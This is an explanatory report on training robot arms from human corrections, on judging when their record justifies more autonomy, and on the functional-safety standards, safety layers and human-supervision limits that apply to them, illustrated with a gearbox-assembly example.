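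*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how quickly mistakes can compound. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert demonstrated, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a handover takes 100 steps. An arm that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.1 mistakes per handover, while one that got every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 4.9. Doubling the handover to 200 steps raises these averages to 0.2 and almost 19.

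Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task while a recorder stores the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far.
5. The engineers repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

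In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions during step 2, so that the robot doesn't spend its time in situations a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. When the policy learned only from an expert's driving, extra laps didn't help, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

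In theory, DAgger makes the number of mistakes grow in proportion to the task length T instead of T². This assumes that some policy can fit all the collected data well and that an expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. An expert can quickly correct a gripper that is 2 cm off, but can't quickly recover a bracket dropped into an open gearbox. The best corrections often begin slightly early, because the supervisor has to step in before a mistake like that happens.

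### When the person decides

Step 3 is awkward for people because a modern arm may receive 50 commands a second, and an assembler can't say what she would have done at each of those moments while the arm is doing something else. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where "HG" stands for human-gated, lets the person take over completely instead. The person watches, takes control when the policy gets into trouble, steers back to safety and then returns control. Only the recovery goes into the training data.

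Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each policy started with 10,000 examples of human driving and got about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the human-gated policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy that only copied demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

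They also recorded how uncertain the policy was whenever the person took over, measured by how much several trained versions of it disagreed. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty for the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, a car that started in a situation above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it. Takeovers can therefore also help a robot learn when to ask a person to take over.

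This is useful because a human-gated method needs someone to watch constantly and react quickly. A safety driver in a test car can do that, but an assembler who is busy building a gearbox hardly can.

### When the robot asks

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when a situation is *novel*, meaning that several versions of the policy disagree about what to do, or *risky*, meaning that the robot estimates a low chance of completing the task. Checking only for novelty would miss steps that stay difficult however often the robot has seen them. For example, placing a bracket in someone's hand is familiar after a thousand handovers, but a small error still matters.

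The supervisor sets a budget for the robot's requests, such as 5% of time steps. The robot then sets its novelty and risk thresholds so that 5% of the situations it has visited exceed each one. Exceeding either threshold triggers a request, so the actual rate could be close to 10% if the novel situations and the risky ones don't overlap. The robot takes control back once its chosen action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its usual level. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth.

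Ten people used the method to supervise three simulated robots while doing a concentration task of their own. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better on their own task.

A robot can also be unsure what the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. In the paper's method, KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Because the model can give a wrong step high confidence, KnowNo sets a confidence threshold using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that draws on past cases with known answers. If exactly one option reaches the threshold, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person for help.

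### How a success target determines the number of questions

Suppose the tray holds three kinds of bracket and the assembler often just says "bracket". For each of 19 past requests, the firm records the model's confidence in the bracket she wanted, then ranks these figures from highest to lowest. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the threshold is the figure at position (19 + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

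For a 90% target, that is the 18th figure. A new request is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 possible positions when ranked with the old ones, so there is an 18 in 20 chance that the right bracket's confidence is high enough to pass the threshold.

Suppose the 16th, 18th and 19th figures are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. Four new requests then come in:

| Confidence in the three brackets | 80% target (threshold 0.45) | 90% target (threshold 0.25) | 95% target (threshold 0.10) |
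|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| 0.62, 0.30, 0.08 | Acts | Asks | Asks |
| 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | Asks | Asks | Asks |

If these four kinds of request were equally common, raising the target from 80% to 95% would triple the number of questions. With 19 past requests, the highest target the firm can set is 95%, and a 99% target would need at least 99 past requests.

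The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor. If the model often assigns high confidence to wrong answers, the threshold is set very low and the robot asks for help almost every time, so the method is safe to try with a weak model but not very useful. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with. They used 400 calibration cases and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for that particular set of cases.

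The guarantee has three limits. New requests have to resemble those used to set the threshold, so a threshold set with steel brackets doesn't cover aluminium ones. The target is an average over all requests, so a rate of 90% overall could include 60% for one kind of bracket. The guarantee also covers only the choice of bracket, so the arm can choose correctly and still drop it.

### Learning during deployment

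In these experiments, robots mostly trained before they did useful work. Sirius, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), combined training with work. A robot did its task while a person watched and took over when necessary, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the policy on the resulting data and redeployed it.

Their main idea was to weight parts of the recording differently. They gave corrections more weight, because people intervene at the moments that matter most. The robot's actions just before a correction got no weight, because they had probably caused the problem. The researchers reported success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. But somebody still had to watch the robot all the time, which they named as a problem for later work.

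In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures. Over three rounds of evaluation, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. This difference overstates ARMADA's advantage, because ARMADA needed more intervention in the first round and so had more room to improve. Corrections can also come from an AI model instead of a person, as in *ESI* (2026). This saves labour but leaves the robot dependent on the model's judgement.

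### Learning from results as well as corrections

Most of the strongest recent work starts from *vision-language-action models*, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one of these models on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it with RECAP, a method that learns from the robot's own attempts as well as from corrections.

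First, the robot attempts a task many times. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert operator steps in during some of them. Second, a separate model, the *value function*, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Comparing its predictions before and after the robot acts shows whether the actions helped. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 70. The robot has come 30 steps closer to success in ten steps, so its actions had an *advantage* of +20. If the second prediction were 105, the advantage would be −15.

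Third, the policy trains on all the data, with each action marked as having a positive or negative advantage. Corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to tell the two kinds of action apart, so engineers can then instruct it to produce only positive ones.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Success above 90%, 50% more items per hour |
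| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one shirt with its collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

For making espresso and folding a wide range of laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. These are good results for tasks with liquids, cloth and cardboard, but they take a lot of practice. One round of 960 box attempts would take 160 hours of robot time if each attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed. Box output fell after the first round before it doubled, so a firm that judged the method after one round might have given up too soon.

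Two of the three tasks in the table improved without any corrections, and the researchers didn't test box assembly without them, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over is disruptive and even experts correct inconsistently.

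### Corrections that aren't worth copying

Marking every correction as good seems risky if experts are inconsistent. RECAP does so for simplicity, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, does the same. This is probably reasonable when a trained operator moves a simple arm. But *ROVE* (2026) points out that humanoids are so hard to control remotely that people's corrections can be hesitant, inefficient or wrong. It uses a value function to judge the corrections too, and reports better results than the methods it was compared with.

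A correction can also be right in one respect and arbitrary in another. When the assembler guides the gripper onto a bracket, she may always bring it to the same height but approach from either the left or the right. *BEE* (2026) predicts how consistent people's corrections are in each direction of movement. The policy must stay close to the human example in directions where people agree, but can depart from it in the others.

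A few words can sometimes clarify a physical correction. If a person takes over and holds a mug upright, the robot can't tell whether the angle or the height mattered. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), people add a short explanation, and a vision-language model uses it to work out what they were correcting and when the correction applies. In tests on real robots, this method completed 61.0% of the work in its tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next best method. The lessons also carried over to new objects and scenes, which would help a firm that changes products every few weeks.

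### From specialists to working robots

RECAP produced a separate specialist for each task. Its successor, described in *π0.7* (2026), is a single model that learned partly from the specialists' practice runs. Its training data also included human interventions and failed attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When engineers run the model, they ask for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. It matched the specialists' success rates at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it was faster at diverse laundry and boxes. A version trained without the robots' own evaluation runs did worse on all these tasks.

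People can also correct this model by talking to it. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by itself but succeeded when given step-by-step spoken instructions. After several sessions, engineers trained a second policy to generate the instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a person coaching it.

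The model also folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e cobot arms, although its training data included no laundry folding on those arms. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded 80% of the time, matching experienced human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time. The Decoder is more sceptical about the air fryer result, because the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

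Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two of the firms already using such models in paid work. Weave, which folds laundry with robots in San Francisco, halved its interventions per load by adding its own data to the model's initial training. Ultra, which packs online orders, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy and uses its remote operators' interventions as data for the next model. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in a trial programme. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers upload data, retrain a model, test it on their own robots and use the failures to decide what to collect next. One firm, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of metal spacers after four days of this. A small manufacturer could soon run this whole process without employing a machine-learning team, but it would still have to judge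 for itself whether the robot had improved.

### When fewer interventions don't mean a better robot

The usual evidence of improvement is a falling intervention rate, but this depends on the supervisor and the work as well as on the robot. Leaving aside unnecessary takeovers, the number of interventions is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share that the supervisor catches. Suppose the gearbox arm makes 1,000 handovers a month:

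| | Mistakes | Interventions | Mistakes nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Later, if the robot has improved | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Later, if the supervisor has stopped looking | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Someone who saw only the interventions could not tell the last two rows apart. The firm can find out which one applies by inspecting a random sample of the handovers in which nobody intervened. In a sample of 200, it would expect about one mistake if the robot has improved and about twelve if the supervisor has stopped looking.

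Missed mistakes can also spoil the training data. If engineers treat every handover without an intervention as a good example, the policy will learn to repeat the mistakes nobody caught. Labelling the result of each attempt separately, as Amin and colleagues did, prevents this as long as the labeller checks each one.

The rate can also fall because the work has become easier. Suppose the supervisor intervenes in 2% of steel handovers and 20% of aluminium ones. In a month with equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 11%. If 90% of the next month's handovers are steel, the rate falls to 3.8%, even though the robot is no better with either metal. Engineers could detect this by reporting the rate separately for each kind of part, or by testing every new policy on a fixed set of handovers, including difficult ones, that they never use for training.

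A third possibility is that the robot has learned one person's habits. If the day-shift assembler is left-handed and keeps pulling the gripper to her left, the arm will eventually go there by itself. She will then intervene less often, but a right-handed colleague may have to reach further. The firm should compare intervention rates between people and test the new policy with someone whose corrections weren't in the training data. It also helps to record whether each intervention prevented a failure or only suited the person's preference.

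When a robot decides when to ask for help, how often it asks may reflect only its settings. A robot with a fixed budget for requests, as in ThriftyDAgger, will keep asking at about the same rate even as its skill improves, because it always asks about the hardest few per cent of situations. Raising the budget or lowering a success target changes the rate without changing the robot's skill.

The rate is also a poor measure of how much work the supervisor still has. If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could be one long takeover or 200 takeovers of five seconds each. Hoque and colleagues also count the time lost in switching. If each switch takes ten seconds, the single takeover still uses about 17 minutes of the supervisor's time, but the 200 short ones use about 50 minutes.

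The clearest test of the robot is to let it work without help. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which presents Sirius's successor for robot fleets, reports separate scores for the policy alone and the policy with a person helping. At the gearbox bench, engineers could run the old and new policies on the same brackets in random order, stepping in only to prevent harm and counting each intervention as a failure. Someone who doesn't know which policy was running should judge the results. The rarer the failures, the more handovers the engineers need to test.

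## Deciding whether the record justifies more autonomy

The retrained gearbox arm now hands over aluminium brackets with few corrections, and the firm would like to stop paying someone to watch it. A supervisor would stay on call, but nobody would see most of the handovers. The firm can use the arm's record to estimate fairly precisely how often it will drop a bracket, but evidence about injuries still has to come mainly from how the safety functions were designed and tested.

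### A procedure for the decision

A firm can make the decision in five steps:

1. State exactly what the robot may newly do: the task, the objects, the speed and the people who may be present.
2. List what could go wrong, keeping failures that spoil the work apart from those that could hurt someone.
3. Set a pass mark for each item before collecting any data.
4. Run the robot under the new conditions while a supervisor watches.
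5. Grant the permission, refuse it or narrow it.

A permission for more autonomy has to be specific enough to test, and "more autonomy with brackets" is too vague. A testable one could let the robot arm hand one model of aluminium bracket to one seated assembler, at no more than 0.25 m/s, under the usual lighting, with a supervisor who can reach the bench within two minutes. If apprentices often stand behind the assembler to watch, the permission has to cover them, or the firm has to keep them away.

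The list should start with the mistakes the supervisor has been catching, since nobody will be there to catch them. The arm may drop a bracket, pick the wrong one, or hold it out with a sharp edge towards the assembler's palm. A dropped bracket delays the work by a few seconds, but a wrong one may end up inside a finished gearbox, so it needs a stricter pass mark. The pass mark for the sharp edge is a measured pressure, because you can't tell from a count of successful handovers whether an edge will cut someone.

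People who set the pass mark after the test tend to find reasons not to count the failures. They may also repeat the test until the robot passes. If a robot with an unacceptable failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a test, ten attempts with the robot unchanged give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

During the run, each intervention counts as a failure, as in the comparison of old and new policies. If the arm does well in the morning but badly when low sun shines into the camera, the firm could limit the permission to the morning shift. It should then test that shift again with new handovers, because a month of data divided by hour, part and person will contain some combination that looks excellent by luck.

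### How many handovers are enough

If the arm fails in 10 of 1,000 supervised handovers, its observed failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. An arm with a true rate of 1.8% would have about a 3% chance of failing 10 times or fewer, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would have about the same chance of failing 10 times or more. The result therefore supports a claim that the arm's true failure rate is below 2%, but not that it is below 1%.

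When there are no failures at all, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of handovers. About 300 handovers without a failure are therefore enough to support a rate below 1%. This is the shortest test that can, but it will reject many good robots:

| Test for a failure rate below 1% | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.2% |
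|---|---|---|---|
| 299 handovers, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 handovers, up to 4 failures allowed | 3% | 44% | 95% |

Even the longer test would reject more than half of robots that are twice as good as required. A firm that expects its robot to only slightly exceed the pass mark has to plan for several thousand handovers or accept a lower pass mark.

International guidance takes a similar approach. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It bases the size of a test on the target failure rate and the required confidence, and matches the test conditions to the limits of intended use. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

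The arithmetic assumes that each handover is an independent trial. The firm learns less from handing over a thousand brackets from one delivery in three days of steady weather than from handing over a thousand from several deliveries over a month.

### What an accident-free record shows

Suppose harmful events happen at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So after *T* hours without a harmful event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour.

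A year of single shifts is about 2,000 hours. If nobody gets hurt in that time, the firm can conclude the injury rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per hour. But a robot at that limit would injure someone three times a year, which no firm would accept.

To show that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the firm would need about 3 million hours without a harmful event. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 1,500 years if it works single shifts. A fleet of 1,000 robots could accumulate those hours in about four months of continuous work. The hours would count as one record only if the robots had the same policy, tools and surroundings, which is unlikely if each customer adapts them. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

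It takes far less data to show that a robot is unsafe than to show that it is safe. One contact above the force limit in the first week is enough to stop the trial. Near misses, such as a hand under the descending gripper, are common enough to reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. But the firm can't calculate an injury rate from them without knowing how many near misses occur per injury, and nobody has that figure for a new installation.

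### What performance level d means

Engineers use calculations to support claims about such rare failures. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, grades safety functions by how often they have a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves them unable to protect people. Level d, which most cobots' safety functions have to reach, means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit is equivalent to one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

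No one tests a single robot for that long. The calculation starts from the failure rates of parts that manufacturers have made and tested in large numbers, then accounts for how the design combines those parts. Suppose a protective stop has two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Every hour the controller compares the channels and stops the arm if one has failed. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail between two checks about once in 10 billion hours.

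The two channels rarely fail independently. If 2% of failures disable both together, perhaps because coolant leaks into their shared housing, the stop fails at a rate of 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is still within level d, but it is 2,000 times the rate for independent failures. The calculation also leaves out design errors. If an engineer enters the wrong stopping distance, both channels will use it from the first day, so reviews and tests have to find such mistakes.

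A safety function's failure rate measures how often the function fails, not how often people are injured. A failed stop hurts someone only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault and the contact is hard enough to injure. At a busy bench, someone will probably be in the way soon after the failure. If one such contact in ten caused an injury, a stop that failed at 10⁻⁶ per hour would lead to about 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. The total injury rate could still be much higher, because the robot can injure people even when the stop works. For example, the arm could push a burred bracket into someone's hand because nobody measured the pressure at that edge.

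After a year without incidents, a manager may want to raise the speed limit above the tray from 0.16 to 0.3 m/s. But that record comes from the lower speed, and there may have been no incidents only because nobody had a hand under the gripper at the wrong moment. The firm would have to measure the contact again at 0.3 m/s, because good experience can't replace a verified safety design.

### A safety layer independent of the policy

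A learned policy is hard to verify directly because it can choose movements that nobody anticipated. An alternative is to add an independent safety layer, a simple, separately verified controller that can slow or stop the robot whatever the policy commands. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, describes two ways to do this, with a conventional back-up that can take over from the AI or with a supervising function that can keep the AI's actions within safe limits.

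Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, combined the two in a layer called SARA shield. On their robot, it repeats these steps about every 6 milliseconds:

1. It plans the next short movement towards the policy's goal, followed by a braking movement along the same path that ends in a standstill.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during both movements, and all the space each part of a person's body could reach in that time. It assumes that people move at up to 1.6 m/s and allows for errors and delays in measuring where they are.
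3. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm can't touch anyone and the plan passes.
4. If they do overlap, the layer checks whether the arm could clamp the person against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. It can rule this out if the gap stays wider than the body part, or if the whole link is moving away from the surface.
5. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape.
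6. If the plan passes, the arm makes the short movement. Otherwise it follows the braking movement from the last plan that passed.

The arm starts at a standstill and moves only when it has already checked a way to stop. As long as the assumptions hold, it can therefore always stop safely, even if the policy outputs an absurd command. The arm can speed up again as soon as a new plan passes the check, so it often slows down without stopping.

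When the tool has an edge, the energy limit for contact with a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away, but only 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp it. A gripper with an effective mass of 4.3 kg could therefore move at about 0.42 m/s in the first case and 0.10 m/s in the second.

To measure the cost in speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its path under different safety methods, compared with no protection at all:

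| Safety method, with a blunt tool | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as possible clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

In a test with people beside the moving robot, the robot completed 93.7% of the path with SARA shield, compared with 55.9% with the method that stops at the last moment. Simple limits can make a learned policy almost useless, and these results strongly support using SARA shield's more complicated calculation.

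The evidence on safety is more limited. The researchers drove the arm into a measuring device 100 times, with four tool shapes and limits for five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. But they entered the person's position by hand, so the trials tested the energy limits but not the detection of people. In the experiments with people, a motion-tracking system supplied the positions, and a factory would need another sensor just as dependable.

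Some of the energy limits also look doubtful, and proving that the robot stays within them doesn't show that they are right. They allow a free hand to receive 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 joules from a blunt surface, although a wedge is surely at least as harmful. The blunt limit comes from a draft of the ISO standard. The wedge limit comes from skin-injury experiments and assumes that human skin resembles an animal's dewclaw.

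The method also assumes that people don't move into a harmful contact. If an assembler swings a hand into a slow-moving edge, the hand's own speed may cause the injury.

Emergency braking can also carry a robot arm off its planned path, because its joints may stop at different times when the mechanical brakes engage. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* (Walter, Bexten and colleagues, 2022) calculates the space the arm could enter under every combination of joint braking distances. This space is larger than the space for an ideal stop, so the robot has to keep further away from people.

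### What a safety layer can't catch

SARA shield checks positions and energies, so a wrong bracket passes every check if the arm delivers it gently. The gearbox may fail months later and injure someone who has never seen the robot. Catching the wrong bracket takes a separate inspection, such as a barcode check or a gauge that only the right bracket fits.

The arm could also hurt the assembler without hitting them. It may hand over a part that is hot from the previous machine or wet with solvent, or release a heavy housing too early and let it fall.

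Even the energy check depends on someone describing the tool correctly. If the settings list the gripper as blunt but it picks up a bracket with a sharp edge, the layer allows 0.49 joules against a clamped hand instead of 0.02, nearly 25 times the correct limit. The policy chooses what to pick up, so it can make the layer's settings wrong without changing them. A firm can guard against this by applying the sharp-edge limit to every object, or by using a separate sensor to confirm what is in the gripper.

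### Can a learned system be trusted to detect people?

A safety layer that relies on people's positions needs a way to locate them. Learned vision systems can do this and, unlike ordinary safety scanners, can tell a hand from a shoulder. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested four such systems with a depth camera and a KUKA cobot that tightened three screws on an engine block. The robot slowed to a speed safe for contact whenever a person came too close.

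| Detection method | Longest delay measured | Distance a person walks in that time | Allowance for depth error | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |

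The task took 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner, and the best learned methods cut that by about 15%. Without any detection, the robot had to move at its slowest permitted speed throughout and took 35.1 seconds.

The saving would probably shrink under stricter safety assumptions. Bricher and Müller set their allowance for position errors at the average error plus one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about one reading in six would exceed that allowance. They also allowed only 5 mm for the robot's own movement, which covers just the time needed to read its joint positions. At its top speed of 1.6 m/s, the arm could move half a metre or more towards the person before it slowed down.

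Missed detections are a more basic problem, since extra distance can't make up for them. In some poses, the body-recognition system didn't find the person at all. Each three-minute measurement included about 1,000 readings. Even if a system found the person in every reading, the rule of three would only put its miss rate below 0.3%, which at that pace could still mean one miss a minute. A single miss may do no harm, since the next image comes a fraction of a second later. But misses tend to occur in a row, because a person who crouches behind the engine block stays there for a while.

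This falls far short of evidence for level d. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task, and they state that their framework is not a certified or deployable safety system. In 2022, Walter and colleagues also wrote that safety-rated camera-based detection was still in the future, and they considered a combination of several AI techniques the most promising approach.

Such a combination helps only if the systems make different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if their errors were independent. If they share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because both fail in deep shadow, they would both miss about one in 10,000. Two cameras running copies of the same model would share most of their misses. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend varying the development teams, training data, sensors and kinds of AI.

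TR 5469 doesn't rule out AI in safety functions, although it notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid it. It classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety. A learned detector that controls the protective stop belongs to the highest usage level, A1. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, separation prevents it from having any effect. TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III.

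A firm could still use a learned detector for extra protection. If a certified scanner sets the robot's maximum speed and the detector can only reduce it further, a missed detection leaves the assembler no worse off than with the scanner alone. This setup fits level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk and isn't critical if it fails. But the firm gives up the benefit Bricher and Müller measured, which came from letting the robot move faster when the detector reported that people were far enough away.

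Even if an independent layer controls its movements, the gearbox policy would fit level C rather than level D if it keeps swinging close to the assembler. That would make the protective stop act more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in how often such a function is needed as an example of level C. Its example classification allows AI to keep learning during operation only at level D. At the other levels, training has to happen offline, before the firm releases the new version.

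*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, criticises the draft classification for ignoring the risk of the system as a whole. A detector guarding a weak arm holding a sponge gets the same usage level as one guarding a heavy arm holding a blade. This is a fair objection to using the classification alone, so a firm still has to assess its own installation.

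ISO and IEC are also developing a successor to the current guidance, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part containing the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

### What to retest after a change

The arm's record applies to a particular policy, tool and place. Suppose the old policy failed in 5 of 2,000 handovers and an updated one succeeds in its first 200. The new policy's record alone supports only a failure rate below 1.5%. Combining the two records would suggest a rate below 0.5%, but the old results count as evidence about the new policy only if the two policies behave alike.

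An update may change a robot's behaviour even on tasks the engineers didn't mean to change. Retraining on aluminium brackets, for example, can alter how the arm handles steel ones. TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can weaken the model's protection against another, and that continual improvement gradually moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Engineers therefore have to test each update on the easy steel handovers as well as the difficult new ones.

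| Change | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | Success with every part, the arm's path, how often it triggers the safety functions | A fixed set of handovers with old and new parts, then a supervised run; contact and clamping wherever the path is new |
| New gripper or workpiece | Grip, sharpness, contact area, weight, stopping distance | Force, pressure and stopping distance, then a supervised run |
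| New camera or lighting | What the policy sees, and whether any learned detector finds people | Detection of parts and people under the new conditions |
| New site | Walls and tables that could clamp someone, passers-by, local habits | The risk assessment, separation distances and clamping points, then a supervised run |
| New safety settings or software | The limits behind all the earlier measurements | Every safety function that depends on them |

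A small change can have effects in several rows. A heavier gripper changes the grip and also makes the arm harder to stop. Walter and colleagues list payload, joint positions and speed among the factors that determine how far an arm travels while braking. Moving the same robot to a new site can matter just as much. If the bench now stands against a wall, an assembler who could have stepped back from the arm may no longer have room to.

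An independent safety layer makes policy updates much less work to check. If the layer works for any movement the policy can command, engineers don't have to verify the layer's calculations again after each update. They still have to confirm that its assumptions hold, including the tool shape, the load and the list of surfaces that could trap someone. Without such a layer, a new path may need new measurements. For example, an arm that used to approach the tray from above, through a zone with a low speed limit, might now come in from the side at full speed and trap a hand against a gearbox housing.

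The firm has to retest task reliability either way, which limits how often it can update. At 1,000 handovers a month, a 1,000-handover test takes the whole month, so a firm that changed the policy every week would never finish one. The firm can save time by first running the new policy on recorded camera images and looking for decisions that differ from the old policy's. This catches some mistakes before the arm moves, but it can't show whether a different movement would have worked, because the recording contains only what happened after the old one. For most firms, it makes more sense to collect corrections for several weeks and release one well-tested update than to release a small one every few days.

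## Supervising a robot that needs less help

Once the gearbox arm has passed its test, the firm can move the arm's supervisor from the bench to an office across the hall. The arm still fails in about 10 of its 1,000 handovers a month, and the assembler or the supervisor has to deal with those failures. This gets harder as the robot gets better, because people pay less attention to something that nearly always works and get less practice at doing its job.

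### Why attention fades

Checking less is partly reasonable when the arm fails less often. If checking a handover takes 5 seconds, checking all 1,000 in a month takes 83 minutes. That was 50 seconds of checking per failure when the arm failed 100 times a month, but it is more than 8 minutes per failure now that it fails 10 times. Eight minutes is too long to spend catching one dropped steel bracket, but it may be worthwhile to keep a wrong bracket out of a gearbox.

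As failures become rarer, people also miss a larger share of the ones they look at. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

People miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other work to do, as an assembler building a gearbox always does. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the failures. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this kind of research in 2010 and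 concluded that complacency, or too little checking of automation, appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who divides their attention perfectly between two tasks will still miss a failure in one while looking at the other. A firm would have to work out how often a supervisor ought to look before calling them complacent. Although a missed bracket still ends up in the gearbox, this is a good reason not to blame the assembler for missing it.

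### Following a robot that has failed

Seeing a robot fail may not make people more careful around it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on this question, in which 26 people followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. Smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

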